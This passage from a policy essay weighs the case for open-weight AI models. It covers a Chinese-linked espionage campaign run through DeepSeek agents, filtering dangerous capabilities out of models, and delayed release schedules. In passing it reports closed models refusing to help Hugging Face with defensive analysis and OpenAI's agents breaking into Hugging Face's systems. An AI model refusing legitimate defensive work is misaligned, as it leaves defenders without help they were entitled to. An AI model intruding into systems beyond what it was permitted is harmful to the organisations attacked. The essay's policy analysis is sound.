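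|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Sells the chips that open models run on |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Yes | Rent out computing power, and also sell access to closed models |
| Meta and Mistral | Yes | Publish weights and sell access to models |
| OpenAI | Yes | Sells closed models and publishes weaker open ones |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Hosts open models for download |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Sells cyber defence, which needs models that will analyse attacks |
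| Anthropic | No | Sells access to closed models, which compete with open ones |

Anthropic's chief executive replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He says the company has never called for a ban on open-weight models and describes those without dangerous abilities as "a public good". He wants the US to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

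These proposals would affect companies differently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* notes that the US lets Nvidia sell some H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, and tighter chip controls would reduce those sales. Limits on distillation would protect Anthropic's own products. Mandatory tests would apply to everyone, but failing one could hurt an open developer more, because it may have to retrain the model or give up on releasing it, whereas a closed developer can add a filter and keep selling.

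Neither side wants a general ban, so they disagree mainly about which safeguards to require and when. The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If this means waiting until someone has suffered harm, it is a poor rule for weights that nobody can recall after release. If a dangerous result in a test before release counts as a demonstrated harm, the letter is much closer to Amodei's position.

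They also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter says that more people will find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei doubts that this holds in biology, where he fears that models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years to build. Each argument is plausible in its own field, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine needs testing, manufacturing and distribution. Early access is therefore more useful to defenders against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, where they may need a head start much longer than a few months.

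### Attacks that used DeepSeek

In October, CrowdStrike described a Chinese-linked espionage group that had used AI agents to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used DeepSeek for most of the work, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence companies and telecoms providers. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into nine organisations.

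A human operator gave instructions at important points, and the models didn't choose the targets. The attack techniques were familiar, so AI seems to have helped mostly with speed and scale. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 similarly found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

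A closed model might have made Vapor Panda's campaign harder. The group's agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, which a careful provider would have had a good chance of noticing. TeamT5 says hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap and has weak safeguards, and Western models take much more effort to misuse.

But it probably wouldn't have stopped the campaign. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the software the group used can also connect to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to the software's documentation. Other Chinese hackers have already used ChatGPT and Claude Code during attacks, NDTV reports. Price wouldn't have been much of an obstacle either. At the $0.30 per million tokens that Revolut reported for GLM, 1.4 billion tokens would cost $420, or $4,200 at ten times that price.

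It is also unclear whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used a hosted version. If the group used DeepSeek's own API, the company could have blocked it without closing the weights. If the group ran the weights itself, withholding the weights of DeepSeek's next model would not have taken away the model the group already had. The case is good evidence that models with weak safeguards help attackers, but weaker evidence that this group benefited because the weights were open.

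### Hugging Face's defence

The best-known example of an open model helping a defender came in July, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models had refused to help. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as the Manhattan Institute recounts.

The attackers in this case were closed models, so keeping their weights private did not prevent the harm. A closed model could have helped with the defence if its provider had already approved Hugging Face for security work, so better access for defenders would have solved much of the problem without open weights. But an organisation under attack may not have time to apply for approval, and it may not want to send evidence containing passwords to another company.

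Hugging Face did not need the most capable model available. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. But GLM-5.2's weights had been public for only a few weeks when the attack happened. If Z.ai had delayed their release by three months, Hugging Face would have had to rely on an older open model, which might not have been good enough.

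### Does restriction concentrate power?

The July letter warns that relying on a few closed models would give a few providers control of critical technology and create single points of failure. Project Glasswing supports this concern to some extent, because Anthropic decided who could use a powerful tool for defence. A small company or volunteer project that Anthropic didn't choose had to wait, even if its software was just as important. Open weights only partly reduce this dependence, because few developers can afford to pre-train the next model.

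Governments can also gain too much power. As a dangerous ability gets cheaper to obtain, a government that wants to stop it from spreading must watch more people and computers. Toner thinks such a policy threatens freedom and is likely to fail.

Amodei worries more about a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the US has and uses it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger exists whether or not that government publishes its weights. Publishing American weights would not remove it either, because that government could use them too and keep its own best models secret.

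The best policy depends partly on how many people would have to misuse an AI capability before it caused a disaster. If one person could use it to start a pandemic, giving it to a million people is dangerous even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If the main danger is that one company or government gains an advantage over everyone else, wider access makes more sense. The risk of concentrated power is therefore a strong objection to restricting all capable models indefinitely, but a much weaker one to withholding a particular dangerous capability for a few months.

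### Release after a set delay

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed that the leading American developers get protection from antitrust law in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The companies want this protection so that they can work together against security threats and distillation, because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors.

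A schedule would help businesses that now hesitate to build on American models because they don't know when or whether the next one will be released. But developers would accept the bargain only if the legal protection was worth more to them than the sales they lost. They would probably offer older or smaller models, as OpenAI and Google already do. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since they must be good enough to compete with Chinese models but safe enough to publish.

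Reaching a fixed date also doesn't mean defenders are ready. A better delay would depend on the model's abilities and on what is already public. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, waiting longer disadvantages users and protects almost nobody, but more time could be valuable if nothing comparable is available.

GLM-5.3 seems to belong in the second group. Other leading open models scored zero on Anthropic's harder test, and Tencent and Moonshot later chose to reduce their new models' cyber abilities. A three-month delay might therefore have given defenders most of that time, but Z.ai waited only two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks.

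Most users would have lost little by waiting. They would have kept GLM-5.2 and could still have used GLM-5.3 through an API if Z.ai had offered one with suitable safeguards. Organisations that needed the newer model's abilities but could not send their data to an outside company would have lost more.

### Publishing weights without some abilities

A developer can also publish a model on time but make it worse at dangerous tasks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent did this with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most people who use these models to write documents or ordinary software lose little.

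One method is to filter material that teaches the dangerous skill out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot remove all the risk. Filtering has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because removing a model's safeguards can't make it reveal something it never learned.

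Moonshot's own results suggest that filtering has limited effect on cyber skills. On the company's cyber test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about nine tenths as high as the version trained with cyber data. This makes sense because much of what a model needs for hacking is also useful for ordinary programming. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, because a developer could remove specialised material on dangerous viruses without making the model much worse at most other work.

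Filtering can also hurt defenders, who need to understand attacks to stop them. A hospital security team using Kimi K3.1 Pro might get worse help than the unfiltered version would have given. Moonshot could reduce this harm by offering the unfiltered version to approved security teams through an API, while everyone else downloads the filtered one. But a team in Hugging Face's position, under attack and not yet approved, would have only the filtered version.
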